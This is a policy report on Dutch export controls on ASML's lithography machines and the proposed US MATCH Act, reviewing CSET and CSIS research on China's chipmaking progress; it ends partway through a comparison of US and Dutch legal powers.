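# Think-tank research on the Dutch export controls on ASML: CSET, CSIS and Clingendael

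## The Dutch controls on lithography machines

ASML is a Dutch company in Veldhoven that builds lithography machines, which use light to project a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. It is the only company that sells the most advanced kind, and its only established competitor in the previous generation is Nikon of Japan. The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports, so it has a large influence on which chips China can make. The United States has pressed the Dutch government for years to restrict these exports more strictly, and a bill now before Congress would take part of the decision away from it. Much of the policy research on the subject comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, and the Clingendael Institute in The Hague.

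### The machines

A chip consists of dozens of patterned layers. For each critical layer, a lithography machine directs light onto a mask that carries the pattern, and optics shrink the image onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. A single exposure can print finer detail if the light has a shorter wavelength or the optics have a larger numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light they can focus.

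The older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light at 248 or 193 nanometres (nm). In a "dry" machine, there is air between the last lens and the wafer. Immersion DUV machines use 193 nm light and fill that gap with a film of water, which raises the largest practical numerical aperture from about 0.93 to 1.35. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light at 13.5 nm, which they make by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin. Air and glass absorb this light, so EUV machines work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses.

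Advanced AI chips depend on the upper end of this range because they pack in tens of billions of transistors, and smaller transistors do more computation for the same power. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, on a 7 nm line that used immersion DUV. (A "node" such as 7 nm is the industry's label for a generation of technology and no longer the size of anything on the chip.) TSMC makes the A100's successors, starting with the H100 in 2022, on lines that use EUV for the finest layers. Chinese manufacturers have no EUV machines and make their best AI chips with immersion DUV.

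### Why the international list covers EUV and misses immersion DUV

Export controls on such goods normally start from the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which some forty states, Russia among them, settle by consensus a common list of dual-use goods: civilian goods with military uses. The European Union copies that list into Annex I of its Dual-Use Regulation, which binds every member state. Lithography machines come under entry 3B001. The entry covers machines with a wavelength shorter than 193 nm, and also any machine with a "minimum resolvable feature size" of 45 nm or less, for which it prescribes a formula:

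minimum resolvable feature size = K × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture, with K = 0.35

K stands for everything else that affects resolution, such as the coating and how the machine lights the mask. The table applies the formula to typical machines of each kind.

| Machine | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Result | 45 nm or less? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry DUV (krypton fluoride laser) | 248 nm | 0.93 | about 93 nm | no |
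| Dry DUV (argon fluoride laser) | 193 nm | 0.93 | about 73 nm | no |
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | about 50 nm | no |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | about 14 nm | yes |
| EUV, high aperture | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | about 9 nm | yes |

EUV machines easily meet both tests. Immersion DUV machines fail the first because their wavelength is exactly 193 nm, and they miss the second by 5 nm, largely because of the value chosen for K. Any K below about 0.31 would have put them on the list, and the 38 nm resolution ASML advertises for them corresponds to a K of about 0.27.

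The Wassenaar formula's larger omission is multiple patterning, in which a manufacturer exposes one layer several times, each time placing new lines between the old ones. A single immersion exposure at 38 nm resolution gives lines that repeat every 76 nm. Two rounds of patterning can produce the tightest metal wiring on TSMC's 7 nm node, which repeats every 40 nm. This adds process steps and more ways to spoil a wafer, since each pattern has to land within a nanometre or two of the last. For advanced chips, the key property of an immersion machine is therefore its overlay, the accuracy with which it places one pattern on top of another, and the formula omits that too.

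### The Dutch measures since 2019

The first Dutch restriction needed no new law, because EUV machines were already on the list of goods that require an export licence. ASML had an order for an EUV machine from a Chinese customer, widely reported to be SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. American officials lobbied against the sale, and the Dutch government did not renew the export licence when it expired in mid-2019. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*).

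The Netherlands next restricted immersion DUV machines. In October 2022 the United States put broad controls on chipmaking equipment for China, and in January 2023 American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an understanding in Washington that the Netherlands and Japan would add their own controls. None of the three governments published its terms. The Dutch trade minister announced the policy to parliament in March and published the Regulation on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment on 30 June 2023. The regulation took effect on 1 September. It required a licence to export some thin-film deposition equipment and immersion machines with an overlay of 1.50 nm or better, which meant ASML's NXT:2000i and later models. ASML had licences to keep delivering these models until the end of the year, but the government partly revoked a licence for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i just before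 it expired.

The Dutch rule did not initially cover two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and 1980i. In October 2023 the United States claimed jurisdiction over their sale to certain Chinese factories, so for about a year ASML needed an American licence for those sales but not a Dutch one. On 7 September 2024 the Netherlands extended its own licence requirement to both models, and those applications went to the Dutch government instead. Since 1 April 2025 the Dutch controls have also covered certain measuring and inspection equipment. In November 2025 the EU added to its control list, Annex I, several kinds of chipmaking equipment that the Wassenaar members had been unable to adopt by consensus. When an item moves from a national list to the EU list, the legal basis changes but the exporter still applies to the same office.

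### Article 9 and the licensing procedure

Article 9 of the EU's Dual-Use Regulation allowed the Netherlands to impose the controls on its own. It lets a member state require a licence to export goods not listed in Annex I, or forbid their export, on grounds of public security or human rights. The state must notify the Commission and the other member states but doesn't need anyone's consent. The Dutch government adopted the controls as a ministerial regulation, which a minister can amend without a vote in parliament.

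The regulation lists goods without naming destinations, so a machine bound for Taiwan needs a licence just as one bound for Shanghai does. Any difference in treatment arises when officials judge the application. ASML applies to the Central Import and Export Office (CDIU), a branch of Dutch Customs in Groningen, with details of the machine, the buyer and the intended use. The CDIU processes the application and issues the decision, but the minister for foreign trade is responsible for it, and the minister's officials at the Ministry of Foreign Affairs assess sensitive cases one by one. The minister can therefore approve a machine for one Chinese factory and refuse the same machine to another.

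### What the MATCH Act would change

American legislators want to remove much of that freedom. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, the Senate sponsors' announcement, argues that restrictions on named Chinese firms are easy to evade through front companies and that American toolmakers face stricter rules than their allied competitors. The size of the gap between American and allied controls has been a main subject of CSIS's work. Under the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), introduced on 13 April, the Commerce and State Departments would have 60 days from enactment to list the equipment and the Chinese factories to be covered. They would meanwhile ask allied governments to adopt matching controls. After 150 days they would have to certify, for each country, either that it had done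 so or that diplomacy had failed and further delay would harm American security. They could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, for an ally already taking verifiable steps.

If an ally had not matched the controls, the Commerce Department would then have to impose American controls on that ally's exports. The Foreign Direct Product Rule already extends American law to some foreign goods made with US technology. The bill would extend it much further, to any foreign product with any American content and any product containing a chip presumably designed or made with American tools. This would probably cover every lithography machine.

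"Matching" would require two controls. The first is countrywide: covered equipment would need a licence for any destination in China, with a policy of refusal. All immersion DUV machines would be covered automatically. The U.S. House of Representatives' version, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), adds "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics", which would remove the test on which the Dutch regulation is based. Under the Senate's wording, other equipment would be covered if China cannot make enough of a comparable product to meet 75 per cent of demand. Existing foreign-owned factories in China would be exempt. The second control is a near-total embargo on particular factories, including those of Huawei, SMIC and the memory-chip maker CXMT, and it covers ordinary as well as advanced equipment. Servicing, which the bill defines to include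 software updates and remote troubleshooting, would also need a licence, again with a policy of refusal.

That last provision matters because lithography machines need constant maintenance. Dutch export licences mostly govern future shipments from the Netherlands, but a ban on servicing would also cause the machines China has already bought to deteriorate.

The bill's text has changed since April. The House bill as introduced would expire after five years, the Senate bill would not, and a House amendment filed in June would give the departments 90 days to produce their first list (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). By mid-July the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced a version, and Senate leaders planned to add the bill to their annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that by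 late August it was in the Senate's defence bill and conservative groups were urging House leaders to keep it in the final text. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so a measure attached to it is much more likely to pass than a standalone bill.

On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed including a group of chip bills in the defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cites Politico. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, lists the MATCH Act among them and describes Scott's approval as the last one needed. Faisal also reports that negotiators softened the servicing rule, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines instead of facing an outright ban. The April text also formally required a licence, but with a policy of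 refusing applications, so how much the rule has softened depends on whether that policy survives. The bill had not become law as of 5 December.

### The Dutch government's objections

The Dutch government objects mainly to the bill's reach. A foreign ministry spokesperson said that each country sets its own export rules and that extraterritorial measures are "unacceptable between partners" (reported by Stanciuc on 18 November). *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the restrictions went "far, far too far". Sjoerdsma warned that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all. The April text would not go quite that far, because it exempts existing foreign-owned factories and does not automatically include dry DUV machines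 in the countrywide ban. But it would cut ASML off from its most important Chinese customers, and the departments could add dry machines to the list.

China supplied nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, according to Stanciuc. Quell writes that the company expects the share to fall to around 20 per cent in 2026, a year of record sales driven by demand for AI chips. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has argued that further limits would only push Chinese rivals to develop their own machines faster.

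Sjoerdsma is working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, cites a Reuters report that the government will ask Washington not to enforce the bill if it passes and will consider countermeasures with the EU. At the start of December, Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the restrictions "extremely unwise" while in Paris with President Macron. The Dutch parliament also wrote directly to Congress, an unusual step covered in The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

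### The three institutes

CSET, part of Georgetown University in Washington, opened in 2019 with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving that also funds work on AI risk. It writes mainly for American officials and congressional staff. Its early work on chips identified lithography as China's main chokepoint, an input that a country needs and can buy only from a few foreign suppliers. CSIS, founded in 1962, is much larger and has been independent of any university since the 1980s. Companies, foundations, and the American and allied governments fund it, and it advises both parties in Congress as well as the executive branch. Clingendael, in The Hague, dates from 1983. The Dutch ministries of Foreign Affairs and Defence commission much of its research, and it also trains diplomats, which puts it close to the ministry that decides on ASML's licences.

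## CSET: lithography as China's main chokepoint

In December 2019, a few months after the Dutch government let ASML's EUV licence lapse, CSET published a four-page brief by research fellow Saif Khan. *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* argued that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan could keep China dependent on imported AI chips if they withheld immersion DUV machines as well as EUV.

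### The 2019 argument

Khan began by arguing that training a leading AI system of the time, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, could cost tens of millions of dollars even on chips built for AI, and far more on older or general-purpose ones. Manufacturers usually made the specialised chips at the 16 nm node or smaller, which no country could do with domestic suppliers alone. Khan therefore looked for the inputs that China would find hardest to replace.

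Firms from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands had more than 90 per cent of the market for semiconductor manufacturing equipment (SME), the machines used in chip factories, and six companies had 78 per cent. Lithography was even more concentrated, with only ASML and Nikon supplying advanced machines. American and Japanese firms led in deposition, etching and process control, which Khan called secondary chokepoints.

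SMIC could already make 14 nm chips, but only with imported machines. Without advanced lithography and the secondary equipment, Khan wrote, China's capacity would "eventually become limited to, at best, the 90 nm node". Khan based this figure on Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), a Chinese firm that was developing 90 nm lithography machines, but saw little evidence that even those worked reliably or at scale. The prediction depended on all three countries withholding several kinds of equipment, and Chinese factories could meanwhile keep using what they had already bought.

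Khan also forecast that China would "very likely" fail to build a competitive lithography industry within a decade. The main reason was a shortage of engineers with know-how that people learn only on the job. CSET's analysis and its conversations with experts suggested that this shortage held China back more than any lack of money, blueprints or machines to take apart. Khan added that central planning wasted resources and that the industry favoured established firms. But the brief called this analysis preliminary, and Khan admitted that nobody knew how long a determined Chinese effort would take.

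The brief acknowledged several drawbacks without estimating their size. Toolmakers would lose revenue, at least in the short run. China then accounted for about 15 per cent of ASML's revenue, 28 per cent of Nikon's and 30 per cent of that of Applied Materials, the largest American toolmaker. American firms would lose sales even if the controls covered only lithography, because a factory that cannot print the pattern has no use for the other machines. Companies might move operations to countries without controls, as had happened under American satellite controls, and China might retaliate. Khan left weighing these effects to a later paper.

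### The 2021 decision tree

*Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, January 2021) arranged the possible controls as a decision tree with three goals. The allies would first try to stop China from building advanced chip factories, by withholding equipment, materials or the software that links chip designs to a factory's process. If that failed or proved politically impossible, they would try to slow China's chip designers by withholding design software and licensed designs. Success at either stage would leave China dependent on foreign suppliers, and the allies could then decide which Chinese buyers got advanced chips. They would also have to vet large purchases of cloud computing, since buyers could otherwise rent time on chips they couldn't import.

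Khan thought the first stage more likely to work than the second, and divided its equipment controls into three options.

| Option | What the allies withhold | Who has to take part | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Lithography only, both EUV and immersion DUV | Netherlands and Japan, with American and German controls on components | Simple, and easy to aim at a chosen node | The Dutch may refuse, and China could concentrate its subsidies on lithography |
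| 1B | Other chokepoints, such as atomic layer etching, ion implantation and inspection | United States and Japan, plus others for some machines | Works without the Dutch | Harder to aim at a node, and China is closer to making its own |
| 1C | Both | All of the above | China would have to replace everything at once | The most complex to administer |

Option 1C also had a diplomatic purpose. The United States makes no EUV or immersion DUV machines, so under 1A it would be asking the Dutch and Japanese to restrict their own firms while restricting very little itself. Controlling American equipment too would give the United States some "skin in the game".

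Khan estimated the cost of the controls by the node at which they would start and gave no separate figure for each option. Khan based the estimate on the $13.2 billion that factories in China were expected to spend on equipment in 2021, the 94 per cent of it that would go to American, Japanese and Dutch suppliers, and a typical gross margin of 45 per cent, and assumed that sales would stay depressed for two years. On those assumptions, controls on every factory in China would cost the suppliers $11.2 billion in gross margin, and narrower controls would cost less.

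| Controls start at | Annual equipment spending affected | Gross margin lost over two years | Cost of relying on chips outside the control, relative to 5 nm chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nm | $9.6 billion | $8.2 billion | 25 times |
| 28 nm | $7.5 billion | $6.3 billion | 13 times |
| 16 nm | $1.1 billion | $0.9 billion | 5 times |
| 5 nm | none | minimal | less than 2 times |

Khan favoured controls at 28 nm or 16 nm because China already had substantial capacity at 45 nm, and controls at 5 nm would have had little effect on what it could make. Options 1A and 1C should cost the industry roughly the same at a given node, because factories that lack lithography tools stop buying other equipment too. The options differ more in who bears the political consequences and how easily China could get around the controls.

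The two-year assumption is the most important number here. Khan reasoned that global demand for chips does not depend on where the factories are, so manufacturers elsewhere would buy the same machines to build the capacity that China could not. In the meantime, governments could give affected firms research funding equal to their lost margin, which would also help persuade allies to join. ASML's record sales in 2026 are consistent with Khan's reasoning about demand, but they are weak evidence for it because the boom in AI chips would have raised sales anyway and Chinese customers kept buying for most of the period.

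### Keeping China as a customer

Khan recommended denying chips to the Chinese state, the military and its collaborators, supercomputing centres and human-rights violators, while "broadly" permitting sales for peaceful commercial use. As long as China had to import its advanced chips, the allies could cut off a particular buyer later. Private Chinese customers were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, compared with about $15 billion a year in state subsidies for China's own industry. A general ban would have taken those sales away from the firms whose lead the policy was meant to protect.

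American policy soon moved away from this. The October 2022 controls restricted equipment, as Khan had proposed, but they also restricted sales of the most capable AI chips to every buyer in China, including commercial ones. The chip controls work against the equipment controls, because a Chinese internet company that cannot buy from Nvidia has a strong reason to buy from Huawei, and its orders help pay for the domestic industry that the equipment controls are meant to hold back.

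The MATCH Act is closer to the 2021 paper in some respects. Khan also proposed a presumption of denial, under which officials refuse licences unless there is a special reason to grant them, with exemptions for foreign-owned factories in China. The paper recommended controlling technical data too, so that foreign firms could not repair machines already sold there. But Khan wanted all the producing countries to agree on controls in a new forum, and would have used extraterritorial controls sparingly, where cooperation had failed and the security risk was major.

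### The National Security Commission's recommendation

In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to advise it and the president, recommended much the same policy. Its final report urged the State and Commerce Departments to work with the Netherlands and Japan towards a presumption of denial for exports of EUV and immersion DUV machines to China. The commission expected this to slow Chinese production at 7 nm and 5 nm, and to constrain it at 16 nm and below as older machines became harder to repair or replace.

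The machines, the partner governments and the licensing policy all match those in Khan's paper of two months earlier. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, was also one of the 15 commissioners, and both he and Khan later worked in the Biden White House. It is harder to say what would have happened without CSET. American officials were lobbying the Dutch about EUV before Khan's first brief, so CSET's influence is more plausible on immersion DUV, where there was no comparable earlier campaign.

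### Would toolmakers move abroad?

In CSET's *Preserving the Chokepoints*, published a few months before the American controls of October 2022, Andre Barbe and Will Hunt took up Khan's worry about companies relocating. They asked how much production American toolmakers had already moved overseas, and why.

Company filings suggested a large shift of production overseas. Between 2005 and 2020, the overseas share of Applied Materials' manufacturing floor space rose from 13 to 40 per cent, and that of KLA, which makes inspection equipment, rose from zero to 67 per cent. Applied Materials put about half of its production in Singapore, and Lam Research's largest plant was a new one in Malaysia. Trade data showed much less change. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands still accounted for most SME exports, and Singapore's share had been flat since the mid-2010s. Barbe and Hunt warned that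 exports could take years to reflect recent investment. Reviewers who knew the industry told them that Dutch firms had moved very little.

Export controls did not seem to be the cause. The companies cited foreign acquisitions, skilled workers, government support, and being near customers and suppliers, and none said publicly that trade tensions had driven a decision. Barbe and Hunt acknowledged that such statements are self-serving. But the three largest American toolmakers had also told investors that they could supply blacklisted Chinese chipmakers from their overseas factories if necessary. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that these firms could avoid a purely American control, but much weaker evidence that controls were making them leave.

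Barbe and Hunt concluded that the United States should avoid acting alone. An ordinary American control does not stop a shipment from Singapore. The Foreign Direct Product Rule can, but it gives manufacturers a reason to design American technology out of their products. Barbe and Hunt considered the Wassenaar Arrangement too slow and wanted a smaller regime of allied producers, which governments were then discussing. The 2023 understanding with the Netherlands and Japan brought some of the coordination they wanted, but no standing body or shared licensing rules. The MATCH Act would rely on the extraterritorial method they advised against.

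### Chinese chips from imported machines

Chinese chipmakers are now far past 90 nm. SMIC was making 7 nm chips by 2022, and in 2023 Huawei put one in a mass-market phone, the Mate 60 Pro. In December 2025 the analysis firm TechInsights examined a newer Huawei phone and found a chip made with a later SMIC process, denser than SMIC's 7 nm process but less dense than TSMC's 5 nm. SMIC made these chips with imported immersion DUV machines and multiple patterning.

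This does not refute the 90 nm prediction, because the three governments never adopted the policy it assumed. The Dutch controls on immersion machines began nearly four years after the brief, and officials still judge applications case by case. The controls also have not shut down the machines China already had. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, still argues for a countrywide presumption of denial and for limits on servicing, both of which were in Khan's 2021 paper.

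The new chips do count against Khan's narrower claim in 2021 that refusing China EUV would limit it to 7 nm and that 5 nm production required EUV. SMIC has got part of the way from 7 nm to 5 nm without EUV, so the limit is less firm than the paper implied. Node size is also an incomplete guide to computing power. Liu (2026), in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality*, describes Chinese firms pushing multiple patterning further while also working on advanced packaging and system design, which can partly make up for weaker chips.

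### China's own immersion machines

News from 2026 bears more directly on the forecast about a Chinese lithography industry. In July, The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reported that series production of immersion DUV machines had begun, led by Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. James (2026), in *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough*, named SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT as the first buyers, with about five machines due in 2026 and 20 in 2027. However, Evertiq's *Kina inleder serieproduktion av egen DUV-litografiutrustning* (2026) attributes the news to one insider who spoke to Reuters, and adds that the machines still lag behind ASML's.

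ASML makes about 130 immersion machines a year, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). If China makes twenty in 2027, that would be about 15 per cent of ASML's output. In 2021 Khan expected SMEE's planned immersion machine to process wafers at less than a third of the speed of the leading models. If the new machines are equally slow, China's 2027 output would be equivalent to around 5 per cent of ASML's. The machines are also late, since press reports cited by Khan said the SMEE machine would arrive in 2021 or 2022.

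China does not yet have a competitive lithography industry, and Khan's decade runs until the end of 2029. But competitiveness may be the wrong test for the policy, because a Chinese chipmaker that cannot buy from ASML does not need a machine as good as ASML's. A slow, expensive machine that prints usable chips would weaken the chokepoint if China can build enough of them.

Outside lithography, Chinese toolmakers have advanced faster, as Khan expected when comparing options 1A and 1B. James reports that they now outsell KLA in etching and deposition, but this is weak evidence of progress because KLA mostly sells inspection equipment. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* finds that China progressed most in sectors without export controls.

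### Chinese EUV

Khan was more confident about EUV. The 2021 paper estimated that China would need at least a decade to develop commercial machines and might never succeed, but added that "a surprise is possible". CSET's short summary of its case for policymakers left out those qualifications and said that China would be unable to make its own advanced SME "in the foreseeable future".

China has since got further than that sentence suggests. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine with the help of former ASML engineers. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. If Khan was right that know-how is the tightest constraint, hiring people who already have it is the obvious way around the problem. As of August 2026 the prototype had made no chips, according to James.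 In October, Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was working on EUV (WinFuture, *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie*, 2026).

The same month a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a prototype EUV light source with a claimed 90 per cent of its components made in China. It produces 15 watts, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). ASML's first machines for volume production used sources of about 250 watts, and a weaker source means fewer wafers an hour. The company hopes to begin mass production in three to five years (2029 to 2031). Even then it would have only one component of a lithography machine, which also needs mirrors and the stages that position the wafer.

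The experts quoted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in Seoul suspects that China's announcements are partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless. ASML's history supports the experts' doubts, since the company sold its first EUV machine in 2010 and needed another decade to make the technology viable for mass production. China may go faster because it knows which design worked, but its programme had not made a single chip by the summer of 2026, which leaves less than five years to get an EUV machine into mass production before 2031.

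### The June 2026 dispute

China would have a shortcut if it had obtained one of ASML's EUV machines. In June 2026 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML executives that the US government believed an EUV machine might be operating in China, according to a Bloomberg report described in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026). ASML replied that it had never shipped one there, nor any part specially designed for one. The Commerce Department did not answer when Bloomberg asked whether it had proof, and no evidence has become public.

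The physical obstacles support ASML's account. An EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes, and ASML builds them in small numbers and has to service them constantly. Citing a CSIS paper, Khan wrote more generally in 2021 that there was no precedent for diverting chipmaking equipment within China, because the machines fill rooms, break easily and usually need the manufacturer's help to install.

Components are easier to move than complete machines. Unnamed American officials also accused ASML of exporting EUV-related equipment, but they likewise offered no evidence, and the company denies it. In 2021, Khan had asked the United States and Germany to make sure their controls covered EUV light sources, mirrors and laser amplifiers, because these parts would help Chinese firms build their own machine.

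## CSIS: how far allied controls match American ones

CSET's proposals would work only if the Netherlands and Japan restricted the same machines as the United States on similar terms. Gregory Allen, who directs the Wadhwani AI Center at CSIS, has written three papers on how far they have done so. He wrote the first in early 2023, when the three governments had reached an understanding but would not reveal its terms.

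### Inferring the 2023 understanding

In CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, Allen and Emily Benson tried to reconstruct the deal's terms, starting from what each country's companies sold. The October 2022 rules barred American firms from selling their most advanced machines to Chinese chipmakers. Dutch and Japanese firms had seen little point in spending billions to compete in the categories that American firms dominated, but they might do so for a Chinese market without American rivals. Allen and Benson thought China would need decades to replace the American machines on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. Washington therefore had to ask its allies not to fill the gap, and it would also want them to withhold advanced lithography machines. People with knowledge of the deal confirmed both points to CSIS, and Allen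 and Benson inferred only the details.

Allen and Benson used the American rules to infer which lithography machines the deal covered. Those rules targeted logic chips of 16 nm or below. Machines useful only for such chips needed a licence anywhere in China, with a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned buyers. Machines that also make older chips needed a licence only if the factory produced advanced ones. SMIC could therefore buy neither type for its 14 nm lines, but could still buy the general-purpose machines for its 28 nm lines. Allen and Benson assumed that Washington had asked its allies for something similar, and concluded that the cutoff was probably immersion DUV. They cited CSET's 2021 research and the National Security Commission's report as separate support, although CSET's director had sat on the commission.

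The Wassenaar list covered only EUV, which the Dutch already withheld, so a new Dutch restriction needed another legal basis. Allen and Benson pointed to Article 4 of the EU's Dual-Use Regulation, which covers unlisted goods that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. American officials had justified their own rules by citing China's use of supercomputers to develop nuclear weapons and missiles. Allen and Benson thought this justification was partly meant to remind the Dutch government that it could invoke Article 4 without a parliamentary or EU vote.

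### How the inferences held up

They were right about immersion DUV, but the first Dutch rule left out the older models. Chinese chipmakers responded by buying one of those models, the NXT:1980i. Their orders for it nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, according to the US House's bipartisan Select Committee on the CCP, which investigated the five largest toolmakers in 2025.

CSIS was wrong about the legal basis for the Dutch controls. The government used Article 9 of the EU dual-use regulation, which requires no link to weapons of mass destruction. But CSIS was right that the government could act without new legislation, though ASML had expected parliament to have to pass some.

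Their third prediction, a presumption of denial, is harder to check because they warned that the Dutch might never publish such a policy. In April 2023 the trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, called Dutch policy "country-neutral" and said officials judged applications case by case. Yet Chinese orders for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i fell to zero in 2024, which the Select Committee attributes to the export restrictions. In December 2025 the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) still described most Chinese companies as free to buy the older models, more than a year after the Dutch began requiring a licence for them. If so, Dutch officials were probably approving most applications for the older machines, and anything like a presumption of denial applied only to the newer ones.

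### Chinese toolmakers before and after the controls

In a second paper, which CSIS published in late 2024, Allen answered the complaint that export controls had created China's equipment industry, arguing that the Chinese government had wanted one long before. A 2015 plan called for Chinese immersion DUV machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030, while the American controls that alarmed Beijing, on the telecoms company ZTE, came in 2018. By 2023 Chinese toolmakers supplied just 3.2 per cent of the world's chipmaking equipment and 9.6 per cent of the equipment that factories in China bought. The research firm Bernstein put the second figure at 15 per cent.

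Allen also collected research spending figures for eight listed Chinese toolmakers. Spending grew very fast before and after the controls, but somewhat more slowly after 2021. This weakens the case that the controls caused the boom, though Allen acknowledged that the data fit several explanations. One of the eight, Naura, also makes equipment for batteries and solar panels. SMEE and Huawei's equipment subsidiaries publish no comparable accounts, so the sample leaves out the companies most relevant to lithography.

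Newer figures are less favourable to Allen's argument. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 25 to 35 per cent between 2024 and 2025. The 25 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with Allen's 9.6 per cent for 2023, so the two papers may measure different things. But a ten-point gain in a year suggests that Chinese chipmakers are switching suppliers faster than they were when Allen wrote. Controls are a likely reason, along with subsidies and government pressure to buy Chinese machines.

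### Was China stockpiling?

Allen found that ASML's sales to China had grown faster than its sales elsewhere, despite the controls. The Select Committee later published China's share of ASML's machine sales, by number of units.

| ASML machines | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry lithography | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography | 29% | 44% | 59% |

Allen argued that Chinese chipmakers had bought early because they expected stricter controls. In July 2024 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, had said that Chinese customers would probably buy less while they absorbed what they already had. If most of the purchases had been made early, sales should have slumped afterwards.

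In October 2025 ASML (2025) forecast that its Chinese sales would "decline significantly" in 2026, but a rough estimate in euros shows a smaller change. China accounted for 36 per cent of revenue in 2024, according to the Select Committee. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, a CSIS commentary by Benson and Lexi Linafelter, gives 27 per cent for 2025. (Some press reports give nearly a third for that year, probably because they leave out servicing.) ASML expects about 20 per cent in 2026, according to Zhang's *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (2026). The company's October forecast for total sales appears in *ASML三季度净销售额创单季新高，部分客户就2029至2030年设备采购表达意向* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

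| Year | ASML's total sales | China's share | Approximate sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | €28 billion | 36% | €10 billion |
| 2025 | €33 billion | 27% | €9 billion |
| 2026 (forecast) | €44–45 billion | 20% | €9 billion |

China's share of ASML's sales has fallen mainly because demand for AI chips has raised sales everywhere else. Chinese spending dropped by roughly a tenth in 2025 and has since held steady. Early buying probably explains part of the surge in 2023 and 2024, but Chinese chipmakers also seem to have needed most of the machines for new factories. Fouquet said in October 2026 that factory construction would support Chinese demand in 2027 and beyond. The stockpiling may also never have stopped, since the MATCH Act gives Chinese companies a new reason to buy while they can.

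### Where American toolmakers ship from

In a 2024 paper, Allen estimated what Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA earned from selling chipmaking machines to China, and divided it by the value of all such machines shipped from the United States to China. The ratio was 1.1 in 2016, 1.5 in 2020 and 3.1 in 2024. At a ratio of 1.1, at most about 91 per cent of the companies' sales could have shipped from the United States. At 3.1, the limit falls to about 32 per cent, so roughly two-thirds must have come from factories in other countries.

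American export statistics include machines from other companies, which makes the estimate of the overseas share too low, though customs values may be lower than the final sale price, which would make it too high. Neither error seems big enough to explain a near-tripling.

It is less certain why companies moved shipments abroad. People in the industry told CSIS that the companies did so to avoid American controls legally, and in 2020 KLA's chief executive told investors that a new rule would affect the tools it made in California, but not those from Israel or Singapore. CSET's earlier study had found mainly other motives. Allen concluded that controls must also apply to a company's products abroad, or the United States will lose factories without stopping the sales.

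That risk is smaller for the Netherlands. Allen limited the argument to industries that can move production fairly easily, and lithography is one of the hardest to move. ASML says it would effectively have to stop doing business if it lost Carl Zeiss SMT, the German company that is its only supplier of critical optics.

### Four kinds of control

*Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) compares the legal powers behind American and allied controls. It sorts these powers into four kinds.

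| A licence is needed for | United States | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Listed goods | A national list, with some controls that apply only to China | The EU list and national additions under Article 9, for all destinations |
| Particular buyers (end users) | The Entity List, which includes Huawei and the memory-chip maker YMTC | No such list; the EU can target a company through sanctions, but they need unanimity |
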